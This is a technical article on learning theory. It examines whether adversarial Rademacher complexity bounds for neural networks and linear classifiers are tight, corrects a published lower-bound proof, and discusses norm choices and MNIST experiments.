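# Lower bounds and tightness of adversarial complexity bounds for neural networks

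## What the bounds say and what it means for one to be tight

Adversarial complexity bounds are results in statistical learning theory that limit how much worse a model can do on attacked test data than on attacked training data. An attack makes a small change to an input, often an image, chosen to make the model go wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The standard defence, adversarial training, fits the model to attacked copies of its training data, but it works much better on those data than on new data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an image classifier that correctly classified about 96% of its training images under attack but only 47% of its test images.

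Learning theory bounds such gaps in terms of the richness of the class of functions that the network can learn. These bounds contain factors for the input dimension, the width and depth of the network, and the size of the weights, the data and the attack. Some of these factors may reflect a real difficulty, while others may appear only because the proof is loose. Lower bounds are needed to tell which are which, and a lower bound can concern several different quantities.

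### The robust generalization gap

The n labelled examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and each input is a list of d numbers. A model f turns an input into a score, or one score per class, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and a constant C measures how badly the output fits the label. The attacker knows f and may move x to any point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is the attack radius. The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255, a common setting for images, lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

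The robust risk is the expected worst-case loss on new data, and the robust training risk is its average on the sample:

R̃(f) = E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

R̃_n(f) = (1/n) Σ_i [ max over ‖x′_i − x_i‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′_i), y_i) ]

The robust generalization gap is R̃(f) − R̃_n(f), with the same attack in both terms. At ε = 0 it becomes the ordinary generalization gap. A small gap does not mean the model is good. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network without attacks. It failed on every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so its gap was zero.

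### Measuring a class by its fit to noise

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σ_i, either +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the class H whose values correlate best with those signs, and average the result over all tosses:

Rad_S(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i, y_i) ]

Here S is the sample and "sup" is the largest value any function in the class can reach. For functions that only take the values ±1, the Brown University course slides *Rademacher Complexity* give the two extremes. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because a fixed function's correlation with the coin flips averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1.

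A case with two examples is small enough to work out by hand. Take the functions f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ M, the inputs x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −1, and the label +1 for both. Without an attack, the sum to maximize is σ_1w − σ_2w. With an attack of radius ε, each score falls to its worst value, the original score minus ε|w|.

| Signs (σ_1, σ_2) | Largest sum, no attack | Largest sum, attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|
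| (+1, +1) | 0 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 2M | 2M |
| (−1, +1) | 2M | 2M |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2εM |

Averaging each column over the four rows and dividing by n = 2 gives M/2 without the attack and M/2 + εM/4 with it. The first is the standard complexity of the class on this sample. The second is its adversarial complexity, which replaces each function's value at a point with its worst value within the attack radius. The whole difference comes from the last row, where both signs are negative. There, a function has a larger signed sum when its worst-case scores on both points are low, and a large |w| lets the attacker lower both scores.

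The example used scores, but error guarantees require losses. Let F̃ be the class of worst-case scores and H̃ the class of worst-case losses. If the loss changes by at most L when the score changes by 1, a standard contraction inequality gives Rad_S(H̃) ≤ L · Rad_S(F̃). Most upper bounds use this inequality to pass from scores to losses. There is no general inequality in the opposite direction, because a loss that is constant over the relevant scores has complexity zero however complex the class of scores is. The lower bounds for adversarial complexity mostly concern scores, and the contraction inequality does not turn them into lower bounds for losses.

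### The generalization theorem

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, are the usual reference for the theorem that turns complexity into a guarantee. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh, and at the same time Yin and colleagues, carried it over to attacks in 2018. The extension needs no new proof, because the worst-case loss is itself a function of (x, y) with values between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in the class satisfies

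R̃(f) ≤ R̃_n(f) + 2 Rad_S(H̃) + 3C √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Xiao and colleagues state the bound in this form. Yin and colleagues put an extra factor C in front of the complexity, but rescaling the loss shows that this factor is unnecessary. The two versions agree for losses between 0 and 1.

The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. With C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.022, so the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on the complexity. If the complexity exceeds C/2, the right-hand side exceeds the largest possible loss, and the bound is vacuous because it guarantees nothing. Since the theorem holds for every f, it is a statement of uniform convergence, meaning that training averages lie close to population averages for all functions in the class at once, including functions that no training run would produce.

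### Norms, covers and margins

For neural networks, the class consists of all functions f(x) = W_l ρ(W_{l−1} ρ(⋯ ρ(W_1 x))), where the W_j are weight matrices with limits ‖W_j‖ ≤ M_j and ρ is a fixed activation function applied to each coordinate. The depth is l, and the width h is the size of the largest layer. Xiao and colleagues count the input as a layer, so their h is at least d.

Papers differ in the matrix norm they use. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the entrywise ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute entries. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5, spectral norm 4 and ℓ1 norm 7. The differences grow with matrix size. For the h × h identity matrix, the three norms are √h, 1 and h. Whether width appears explicitly in a bound can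 therefore depend on the norm used. Most bounds contain the product of the layers' norm limits, M_1 × ⋯ × M_l, called the norm product, which reaches 1,024 for ten layers with a limit of 2 each.

Upper bounds on complexity often use a covering number, the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a distance ζ of one of them. Distance is the root mean square difference between two functions on the sample. Xiao and colleagues give the example of the functions wx, where |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B. Two such functions differ by at most |w_1 − w_2|B, so a grid of about MB/ζ weights is enough. For M = B = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the grid has ten weights and so gives ten functions.

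The attack complicates this, because two functions generally have different worst points. Suppose the first function has the higher worst-case score. At the second function's worst point, the second function takes its minimum and the first is at least as high as its own minimum, so the two differ there by at least as much as their worst-case scores differ. That point has size at most B + ε, so the count becomes M(B + ε)/ζ, or fifteen functions when ε = 0.5. Xiao and colleagues call such a point an intermediate adversarial example, and using it lets them handle deep networks. A classical formula, Dudley's integral, then converts covering numbers at all distances into a bound on the complexity.

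The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.6 if the first class is correct and −0.6 if the second is. Yin and Xiao use the ramp loss, which equals 1 for margins of zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin γ. At γ = 1, a margin of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.4. The slope has magnitude 1/γ, so the complexity bound is multiplied by 1/γ. With this loss, the theorem bounds the chance that some attack within the radius causes a misclassification. That chance is at most the share of training points whose margin an attacker can push down to γ or below, plus the complexity and confidence terms.

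### Four things that "tight" can mean

An upper bound is tight if a lower bound matches it up to a constant. In this literature, the lower bound may concern any of four things.

The weakest claim is that on some dataset the complexity is as large as the bound. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with limits on the Frobenius norms, there exist an activation function and a dataset for which the adversarial complexity of the score class is at least of order (B + ε) M_1⋯M_l / √n. Any upper bound that holds for all datasets of norm B and all the activations they allow must therefore contain these factors. Their upper bound has an additional factor of h√(l log l), so it remains open whether the dependence on width and depth is tight even in this weak sense. A lower bound for one dataset also doesn't rule out a much smaller complexity on others, such as photographs.

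A stronger claim is that the upper and lower bounds agree on every dataset. Yin and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, with a formula that gives the adversarial complexity of any sample to within a constant factor. More favorable data can therefore lower the complexity only as much as it lowers the formula's value, up to that constant factor.

Both of these claims are about correlation with coin tosses. Whoever cares about errors will want to know whether the bound matches the worst gap in the class, that is, the largest value of R̃(f) − R̃_n(f) over all f. And whoever has trained a particular network f̂ will care about the gap of f̂ alone. With high probability the quantities line up as follows:

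gap of f̂ ≤ worst gap in the class ≤ 2 Rad_S(H̃) + confidence term.

If the trained network's gap is close to the right-hand side, the worst gap is too. A large complexity on the right does not by itself show whether the two quantities to its left are large or small.

### From complexity back to the worst gap

Part of the way back is open. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, uses a pair of inequalities that he credits to Giné and Zinn. For functions h with values between 0 and 1, write Eh for the population average and z_i for the examples. Then

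½ E sup |(1/n) Σ σ_i (h(z_i) − Eh)| ≤ E sup |(1/n) Σ h(z_i) − Eh| ≤ 2 E sup |(1/n) Σ σ_i h(z_i)|.

The middle expression is the expected worst gap in either direction. The right inequality is called symmetrization, and the left one is called desymmetrization.

Both proofs use a second, independent sample. For the lower bound, we replace each Eh on the left with the value of h on the matching example of the second sample, which can only increase the expected supremum. Swapping the two examples in a pair does not change their joint distribution, so we can drop the random signs, leaving the difference between two sample averages. Each average differs from Eh by at most the worst gap, and the factor ½ accounts for there being two averages.

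The left-hand side contains centred functions, h minus its own average. Koltchinskii shows that going back to the original functions costs at most sup |Eh| / √n. Together the two steps give

expected worst gap ≥ ½ · expected complexity − sup |Eh| / (2√n).

For losses between 0 and 1 and n = 50,000, the subtracted term is at most 0.0023. This is negligible next to a complexity of 0.2, but the term can cancel a complexity of order 1/√n. Some such term is necessary because a class can have positive complexity and no gap. For example, the class containing only the constant function 1 has a gap of zero, but its complexity is about 0.8/√n when complexity is defined with absolute values.

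The result holds on average over samples from a distribution, so one bad dataset is not enough for it to apply. For bounded losses, applying it to a given sample adds another term of order 1/√n. The complexity here has absolute values inside the supremum, which at most doubles it when the class contains the zero function, as Xiao and colleagues assume. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a similar two-sided result, also with correction terms of order 1/√n, for a quantity computable from the sample alone: the largest difference between a function's averages on the two halves of the data.

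The absolute value around the gap matters more. Yin and colleagues cite Koltchinskii for the statement that the complexity on the given sample matches the largest value of population risk minus training risk, up to constants. This is stronger than his inequality and is false in general. Take all losses that equal 1 on a finite set of inputs and 0 elsewhere, with inputs from a continuous distribution. Their complexity is ½, because a function can pick out exactly the examples with positive signs. But every population average is 0, so the large deviations are all in the harmless direction, and no function does worse on new data than on the sample.

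The subtracted term can matter just as much for attacks. In the two-point example, the attack lowered the score of every data point by the same amount, ε|w|, which cancels when one subtracts a training average from a population average. The attack therefore raised the complexity of the score class without changing any of its gaps. With a nonlinear loss, such as the ramp loss, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the attack may well widen the gaps in the loss. A lower bound on the complexity of scores is not enough to prove this, because the proof requires an argument about losses.

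### From the worst gap to the trained network

A gap in one trained network does reveal something about the whole class. *Does Order Matter* (2026) runs the generalization theorem backwards. It first shows, for squared loss, that overfitting on clean data forces a positive robust gap when the network's Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which its output can change) times the attack radius is small enough. The gap in turn forces a minimum complexity, because rearranging the theorem gives

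Rad_S(H̃) ≥ ½ (gap − confidence term).

If we treat the attack as exact, a robust gap of 0.49 would require a complexity of at least 0.23 with the confidence term computed above. The classifier described at the start has roughly this gap.

The reverse inference fails because training may not find the worst function in a class. A large class may contain a function that is right on the training points and wrong everywhere else. That function's gap is close to 1, so a bound of 1 is tight for the class, even if gradient descent on the same data returns a network with a gap of 0.1.

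Shrinking the class to the functions that training produces does not always fix this. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, keep only classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all with test error below a small number τ, and prove that in some settings two-sided uniform convergence still gives a bound no better than 1 − τ. With τ = 0.05, the bound is above 0.95 while the true error is below 0.05. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) lists the settings: a linear classifier, a sufficiently wide ReLU network, and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights. All three concern unattacked data, which is the case ε = 0 of the definitions above, so a uniform convergence bound meant for every attack radius has the same problem.

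*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) looks beyond uniform convergence and defines a bound as uniformly tight if it is close to the true population loss for all learning algorithms and all distributions. In the overparameterized setting, where a network has more than enough capacity to fit its training data, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight. Even a bound that also depends on the algorithm cannot be uniformly tight for an algorithm that is accurate on certain distributions. When Xiao and colleagues apply their bound to a trained network, they set each M_j to the norm of the trained weights and γ to the trained margin, so the bound is computed from the training set and the learned function.

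## Linear classifiers: the exact cost of an attack

For linear classifiers, the bound on adversarial complexity is tight on every dataset. The short proof shows where the factor for the input dimension comes from, and that this factor matters less for errors than for complexity.

A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate and computes ⟨w, x⟩ = w_1x_1 + ⋯ + w_dx_d. With labels y = ±1, it classifies x correctly when the score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive.

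### The worst-case score

An ℓ∞ attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, each independently of the others. The best move is to shift x_j against the sign of y w_j, which lowers the score by ε|w_j|. Over all coordinates this gives

min over ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

With weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.08. This drop depends on the weights and ε but not on x or y, so it is the same for every example.

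The effect of an attack depends on the dimension through ‖w‖₁. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A classifier with weight 1/28 on every pixel has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 28, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers its scores by 2.8. A classifier with weight 1 on a single pixel also has ℓ2 norm 1, but the same attack lowers its scores by only 0.1.

If the ℓr norm of the weights is at most W, their ℓ1 norm is at most WD, where D = d^(1−1/r). The ℓ1 norm equals WD when the ℓr norm is W and all weights have the same absolute value. The factor D is 1 for r = 1, √d for r = 2 and d for r = ∞.

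### The two-sided theorem

To compute the complexity, multiply each worst-case score by its random sign σ_i and add them up. The sum depends on the signs only through a vector u = Σ σ_i y_i x_i and a number v = ε Σ σ_i:

Rad_S(F̃) = (1/n) E sup over ‖w‖_r ≤ W of [ ⟨w, u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ ].

Here v is ε times the number of positive signs minus the number of negative signs. Without an attack, the second term vanishes and the supremum is W‖u‖_{r*}, where the dual exponent r* satisfies 1/r + 1/r* = 1. The standard complexity is therefore (W/n) E‖u‖_{r*}.

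Yin and colleagues prove that for some constant c between 0 and 1, every dataset satisfies

max{ Rad_S(F), c εWD/√n } ≤ Rad_S(F̃) ≤ Rad_S(F) + εWD/√n.

The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. An attack never makes the scores of a linear class less complex, although on some data it leaves their complexity unchanged.

The upper bound follows from maximizing each of the two terms over w separately. The term ⟨w, u⟩ gives the standard complexity. The maximum of −v‖w‖₁ is 0 when v is positive, attained at w = 0, and at most |v|WD when v is negative. Both signs of v are equally likely, so the second term contributes at most ½WD E|v| on average. A sum of n random ±1 signs has mean square n, so its average absolute value is at most √n. The attack therefore adds at most εWD/(2√n), half of the theorem's bound.

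### An error in the published lower bound

The published proof of the lower bound starts with a formula for the supremum. The formula is based on the claim that the best w has the same signs as u. The proof then replaces ‖w‖₁ by ⟨w, sgn(u)⟩ and maximizes the resulting linear function over all w in the ball, which gives W‖u − v sgn(u)‖_{r*}.

The last step again allows weights whose signs differ from those of u. For such weights, ⟨w, sgn(u)⟩ is smaller than ‖w‖₁, so the formula subtracts too little. This doesn't affect the result when v is negative, because the maximizing weights then share the signs of u. But when v is positive and larger than some |u_j|, the entry u_j − v sgn(u_j) has the opposite sign to u_j, and the formula treats a weight that lowers the objective as one that raises it.

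A one-weight example shows this. Let W = 1, u = 1 and v = 3. The true objective, w − 3|w|, has a maximum of 0 at w = 0, but the formula gives |1 − 3| = 2. For positive v, the correct supremum is W times the ℓr* norm of the vector with entries max(|u_j| − v, 0), because the best classifier puts no weight on coordinates where |u_j| is below v.

Such coordinates are common. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image has u_j = 0, which any positive v exceeds. More generally, |u_j| is typically about √n times the pixel's root mean square value, and |v| is typically about ε√n, so the error affects many sign patterns whenever some pixels usually have values below ε.

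The two-example case from the opening section shows how this changes the complexity. When both signs are positive, u = 0 and v = 2ε. The true supremum is 0, but the formula gives 2εM (with sgn(0) read as 1, as the rest of the proof requires). The complexity becomes M/2 + εM/2 instead of M/2 + εM/4, which doubles the attack's contribution.

The constant in the lower bound is also too large by a factor of two. If every input is zero, then u = 0 and the adversarial complexity is exactly ½WD E|v|/n, but the published argument gives a lower bound of WD E|v|/n. The theorem only asserts that some c exists, so a valid proof with a smaller constant would still establish it.

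### A corrected proof

The repair is to pair each sign pattern σ with its opposite −σ, which reverses both u and v. Write A for the supremum at σ and A′ for the supremum at −σ. The weights w and −w have the same norms, so either sign may stand in front of ⟨w, u⟩:

A = sup [ ±⟨w, u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ ]

A′ = sup [ ±⟨w, u⟩ + v‖w‖₁ ]

The two patterns are equally likely, so the adversarial complexity is the average of (A + A′)/2, divided by n.

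To compare with the standard complexity, we put the same w into both suprema, with a plus sign in front of ⟨w, u⟩. Then A is at least ⟨w, u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ and A′ is at least ⟨w, u⟩ + v‖w‖₁. The terms with v cancel in the average, leaving (A + A′)/2 ≥ ⟨w, u⟩. This holds for every w, so maximizing the right-hand side gives (A + A′)/2 ≥ W‖u‖_{r*}. Averaging over the signs and dividing by n gives Rad_S(F̃) ≥ Rad_S(F).

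For the attack term, we want ⟨w, u⟩ to cancel instead. If we put the same w into both forms of A′ and average them, we get A′ ≥ v‖w‖₁. The two forms of A similarly give A ≥ −v‖w‖₁. We choose weights of equal magnitude, so that ‖w‖₁ = WD. Then either A or A′ is at least |v|WD, depending on the sign of v, and the other is at least 0 because w = 0 is allowed. Hence (A + A′)/2 ≥ ½|v|WD.

The last step is to bound E|v| from below. By Khintchine's inequality, the average absolute value of a sum of n random signs is at least √(n/2). The attack term is therefore at least εWD/(2√2 · √n), so the theorem holds with c = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354.

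This is essentially the proof given by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, and they get the same constant. Their upper bound also has the factor ½ derived above. With T = εWD/√n, the corrected theorem reads

max{ Rad_S(F), 0.354 T } ≤ Rad_S(F̃) ≤ Rad_S(F) + 0.5 T.

The two sides differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, and the worst case occurs when the standard complexity equals 0.354 T.

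### Attacks in other norms

Awasthi and colleagues prove the theorem for an attack in any ℓp norm. The worst-case score becomes y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_{p*}, where p* is the dual exponent of p, and the rest of the proof goes through once we know how large ‖w‖_{p*} can be. For weights with ℓr norm at most W, the maximum is WD with

D = max{ 1, d^(1−1/r−1/p) }.

If 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, the ℓp* norm of a vector never exceeds its ℓr norm. The two are equal for a vector with a single nonzero entry, so D = 1. Otherwise, the maximum again occurs when all weights have equal size, and D grows as a power of d.

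| Attack norm | Weight norm | D | d = 196 | d = 784 | d = 3,136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | √d | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same ε means different things in different rows. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can move a point by up to ε√d in ℓ2 distance. When the weights are bounded in ℓ2 norm, this attack has the same attack term as an ℓ2 attack of radius ε√d. The √d in the first row therefore converts between the norm of the attack and the norm of the weights.

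Two early papers reach different conclusions about the effect of attacks largely because they hold different norms of the weights fixed. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, bound the adversarial complexity by M₂B/√n + εM_q/(2√n), where M₂ limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights and M_q limits their dual norm (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack). Their bound contains no d, and they conclude that attacks have a somewhat limited effect on generalization. Yin and colleagues conclude from a very similar upper bound, together with their lower bound, that dependence on the dimension is unavoidable unless the ℓ1 norm is bounded. M_q can be as large as √d · M₂, so d also appears in Khim and Loh's bound if only the ℓ2 norm is held fixed.

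The standard term often contains a dimension factor as well. If the pixels have root mean square value s, a typical image has ℓ2 norm s√d, and the standard complexity for ℓ2-limited weights is between 0.71 and 1 times Ws√d/√n. The ℓ∞ attack adds at most εW√d/(2√n), so the bound on the relative increase doesn't depend on d. With s = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack raises the complexity by less than 5%. For images of this kind, the theorem gives no reason to expect linear classifiers to generalize much worse under attack.

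### Choosing the norm of the weights

The choice of norm changes W as well as D, as Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. So limiting the ℓ1 norm under an ℓ∞ attack does not always give a smaller attack term than limiting the ℓ2 norm, although the table seems to support always limiting ℓ1, and both Yin's and Awasthi's papers roughly conclude this. Suppose a classifier w* labels all the data correctly under attack. A class that contains w* needs W = ‖w*‖_r, so the attack term is proportional to ε‖w*‖₁ with an ℓ1 limit and to ε√d‖w*‖₂ with an ℓ2 limit. The first is never larger, but the two are equal when all of w*'s weights have the same size, because the ℓ1 limit then removes √d from D but makes W larger by the same factor.

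The standard term can favour either norm. Tsilivis and colleagues work out four cases for an ℓ∞ attack, in which w* and the inputs are each either dense or sparse (only k nonzero entries). Nonzero entries are of order 1. The upper bounds, multiplied by √n and with constants omitted, are as follows.

| w* | Inputs | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
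| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When w* is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 limit gives the better bound, even under an ℓ∞ attack. When both are sparse, the two limits give nearly equivalent bounds without an attack. However, for k = 4 and d = 784, the attack adds 4ε with the ℓ1 limit and 56ε with the ℓ2 limit.

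They then tested the predictions on synthetic data with two training methods. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards a small ℓ1 norm. With 4 nonzero weights in w* on average and dense inputs, coordinate descent had the smaller generalization gap even without an attack, and the difference grew under attack, as predicted. With a dense w* and very sparse inputs, it had no advantage, also as predicted. When both w* and the inputs were dense, the bounds suggest that the two methods should perform about equally under attack, but with few training examples coordinate descent's robust generalization gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller. Comparing upper bounds is evidently not a reliable way to rank training methods, even for linear models.

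Training can favour classifiers with a small norm even when no norm limit is imposed. For data that a linear classifier can separate under attack, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps converges in direction to the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that keep every attacked training score at 1 or above. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves convergence to such a maximum-margin direction for logistic regression with any constant step size, and the direction depends on the attack radius. So ordinary adversarial training favours a small ℓ2 norm, for which an ℓ∞ attack introduces the factor √d. The attack partly counteracts this preference, because the same solution minimizes a weighted sum of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, subject to classifying the unattacked data with a margin of 1, and the weight on the ℓ1 norm increases with ε.

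### From complexity to errors

The theorem concerns the complexity of scores, from which we may learn little about errors. As in the two-example case, the attack lowers all of a classifier's scores by the same constant, here b = ε‖w‖₁, which cancels out of the gap in average scores. Across the class, these constants range from 0 to εWD, and the attack term in the theorem is the complexity of these constants.

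With a nonlinear loss the constants no longer cancel, but they still add little to the bound. We assume the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has slope at most L. If b were fixed in advance, the attacked loss would be an ordinary loss with its argument shifted by b, and the contraction inequality would bound its complexity by L · Rad_S(F), with no attack term. Since b depends on w, we place a grid of N ≈ LεWD√n values on the interval from 0 to εWD, apply the generalization theorem at each of them, and round b to the nearest one. Rounding adds at most 1/√n to the bound, and log(2/δ) in the confidence term becomes log(2N/δ), so the dimension factor D now appears only inside a logarithm.

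For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. With ε = 0.1, W = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, L = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the attack term adds 1.23 to the usual guarantee and makes the guarantee vacuous, while the grid argument adds about 0.11. So for two-class linear classifiers, the factor √d is necessary in the adversarial complexity of the scores but not in a bound on the robust generalization gap.

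A result from Cullina and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, does not increase under attack. Yin and colleagues object that this fails to explain why robust generalization is hard in practice. The objection is fair, but a lower bound on the complexity of scores does not explain the difficulty either.

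An attack can still widen the gap through the standard term, because the guarantee divides the standard complexity by the margin γ that remains after the attack. If the attack removes most of the margin, either γ must be smaller or the weights must be larger. Both make the bound larger, by an amount that depends on the data.

### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test the predictions that the robust generalization gap grows with the dimension and that an ℓ1 penalty reduces it. They trained linear classifiers for all ten digits on 1,000 random images, a small sample that makes the gap easier to see. The worst attack on a linear model has an explicit formula, so they trained on exact worst cases. The theory is weaker for ten classes than for two. Their bound for K classes has the same factor d^(1−1/r), but multiplies the attack term by a further K√K (about 32 for ten digits)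 and has no matching lower bound.

The dimension test used two new versions of the images. The small version, with d = 196, replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with a single pixel whose value is the square root of the block's sum of squares. The large version, with d = 3,136, replaces each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels, each with value a/2. Both changes preserve the ℓ2 norm of every image. Without a penalty on the weights, the gap grew with the dimension.

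This agrees with the theorem, in which √d doubles from each version to the next, but the test does not separate the effect of dimension from that of attack size. A classifier for the original images can be adapted to the enlarged ones by putting weight w_j/2 on each of the four copies of pixel j. This preserves the scores and the ℓ2 norm but doubles the ℓ1 norm. No other split of the weights gives the same scores with a smaller ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so for linear classifiers an attack of radius ε on the enlarged images is equivalent to an attack of radius 2ε on the originals. The step from 784 to 3,136 pixels shows that a stronger attack widens the gap, which would also be true under any theory in which ε and d enter through ε√d. The step from 196 to 784 has no such equivalence, because merging pixels also discards detail.

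In the penalty test, they added λ‖w‖₁ to the training objective, summed over all ten digits' weights, and varied both λ and ε. They ran each combination ten times, each with a fresh sample of 1,000 images. The gap fell as λ increased. It also fell with λ for a four-layer network trained on the full MNIST training set, where they used a gradient-based attack instead of the exact one.

The result supports the ℓ1 penalty as a way to reduce the gap, but it doesn't show that choosing the ℓ1 norm over another norm matters. A strong enough penalty on any norm drives the weights towards zero, and a classifier with zero weights has no gap. Testing the role of the norm would require comparing ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties at equal robust training error. Tsilivis and colleagues' synthetic experiment comes closest to this. Both of its training methods could fit all the attacked training points, and the method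 that favours a small ℓ1 norm usually had the smaller gap.

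## When adversarial complexity is larger, equal or smaller

For linear classifiers, an attack adds between zero and ½εWD/√n to the complexity. The amount depends on the size of the attack relative to the inputs, and it is close to zero on image data. For other classes, an attack can also lower the complexity, sometimes to zero.

### The excess for a single weight

Take a classifier with one weight, |w| ≤ W, and keep the earlier notation u = Σ σ_i y_i x_i and v = ε Σ σ_i. For a given sign pattern, the largest value of wu − v|w| is W max(|u| − v, 0). The opposite pattern reverses v and leaves |u| unchanged, so the two suprema average to

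(W/2) [ max(|u| − |v|, 0) + |u| + |v| ].

If |v| ≤ |u|, this equals W|u|, the same as without an attack. If |v| > |u|, it is larger than W|u| by W(|v| − |u|)/2. Hence

Rad_S(F̃) − Rad_S(F) = (W/2n) E max(|v| − |u|, 0).

Only the sign patterns with |v| > |u| contribute to the excess. In the two-example case from the opening section, the two patterns with matching signs have u = 0 and |v| = 2ε, and the other two have v = 0. This gives the excess of εM/4 found there.

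The excess is zero if every y_i x_i equals the same number c ≥ ε, because then |u| = c|Σ σ_i| is never below |v|. In this case all examples receive the same score, so the complexity depends only on the length of the interval that the score covers as w varies. This interval runs from −Wc to Wc without an attack and from −W(c + ε) to W(c − ε) with one, so its length is the same. The excess is also zero if the y_i x_i differ slightly, as long as their distances from c add up to no more than c − ε. But for c = 1, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the average distance can be at most 0.0009, so a large sample of real measurements will not meet this condition.

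The excess is positive if all inputs equal c and half of the labels are negative. Let P be the sum of the signs on the positive examples and Q the sum on the negative ones, so that u = c(P − Q) and v = ε(P + Q). Whenever P = Q ≠ 0, the data cancel and the attack term doesn't. For large n, P − Q and P + Q behave like independent normal variables with variance n, and integrating over them gives

relative excess ≈ ½ ( √(1 + (ε/c)²) − 1 ).

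This is about 0.25% for ε = 0.1c, 21% for ε = c and 450% for ε = 10c. It grows as the square of ε for small attacks, and in proportion to ε only when ε is well above c.

The one-weight formula extends to many dimensions, with |u| replaced by the dual norm of u, when the limit on the weights uses the same norm as the drop in score. Examples are ℓ2-bounded weights under an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1-bounded weights under an ℓ∞ attack. In these cases too, an attack adds nothing to the complexity if |v| is below the dual norm of u for every sign pattern.

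### ℓ2 weights under an ℓ∞ attack

With ℓ2-limited weights and an ℓ∞ attack in two or more dimensions, almost any dataset has a positive excess, however small ε is. To see why, take a sign pattern with v > 0 and u ≠ 0, and let A and A′ be the suprema at this pattern and its opposite, as in the corrected proof. That proof substituted the same w into both. The unattacked problem has value W‖u‖₂, attained at w* = Wu/‖u‖₂, and the average of A and A′ equals this value only if w* is optimal for both.

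The ℓ2 ball is strictly convex (its surface contains no straight segments), so a linear function has only one maximizer on it. For A′, where the attack term grows with the ℓ1 norm, the maximizing weights have sizes proportional to |u_j| + v, which is proportional to |u_j| only if all |u_j| are equal. So the excess is positive if at least one sign pattern with v ≠ 0 gives a nonzero u with two entries of different size. The pattern with all signs positive has v = εn and u = Σ y_i x_i. For inputs from a continuous distribution, the entries of this sum all have the same size with probability zero.

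An attack can have little effect on complexity. For a single example x = (2, 1) with W = 1, the standard complexity is √5 ≈ 2.236. An attack with ε = 0.5 raises it by 0.0122, and one with ε = 0.25 raises it by 0.0029, about a quarter as much. For x = (2, 2), neither attack raises it.

The general expansion has the same form. As long as v is below every |u_j|,

A = W √( ‖u‖₂² − 2v‖u‖₁ + dv² )

and A′ has a plus sign in front of the middle term. The parts proportional to v cancel in the average, which leaves, for small ε,

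excess ≈ (W/2n) E [ v² ( d − ‖u‖₁²/‖u‖₂² ) / ‖u‖₂ ].

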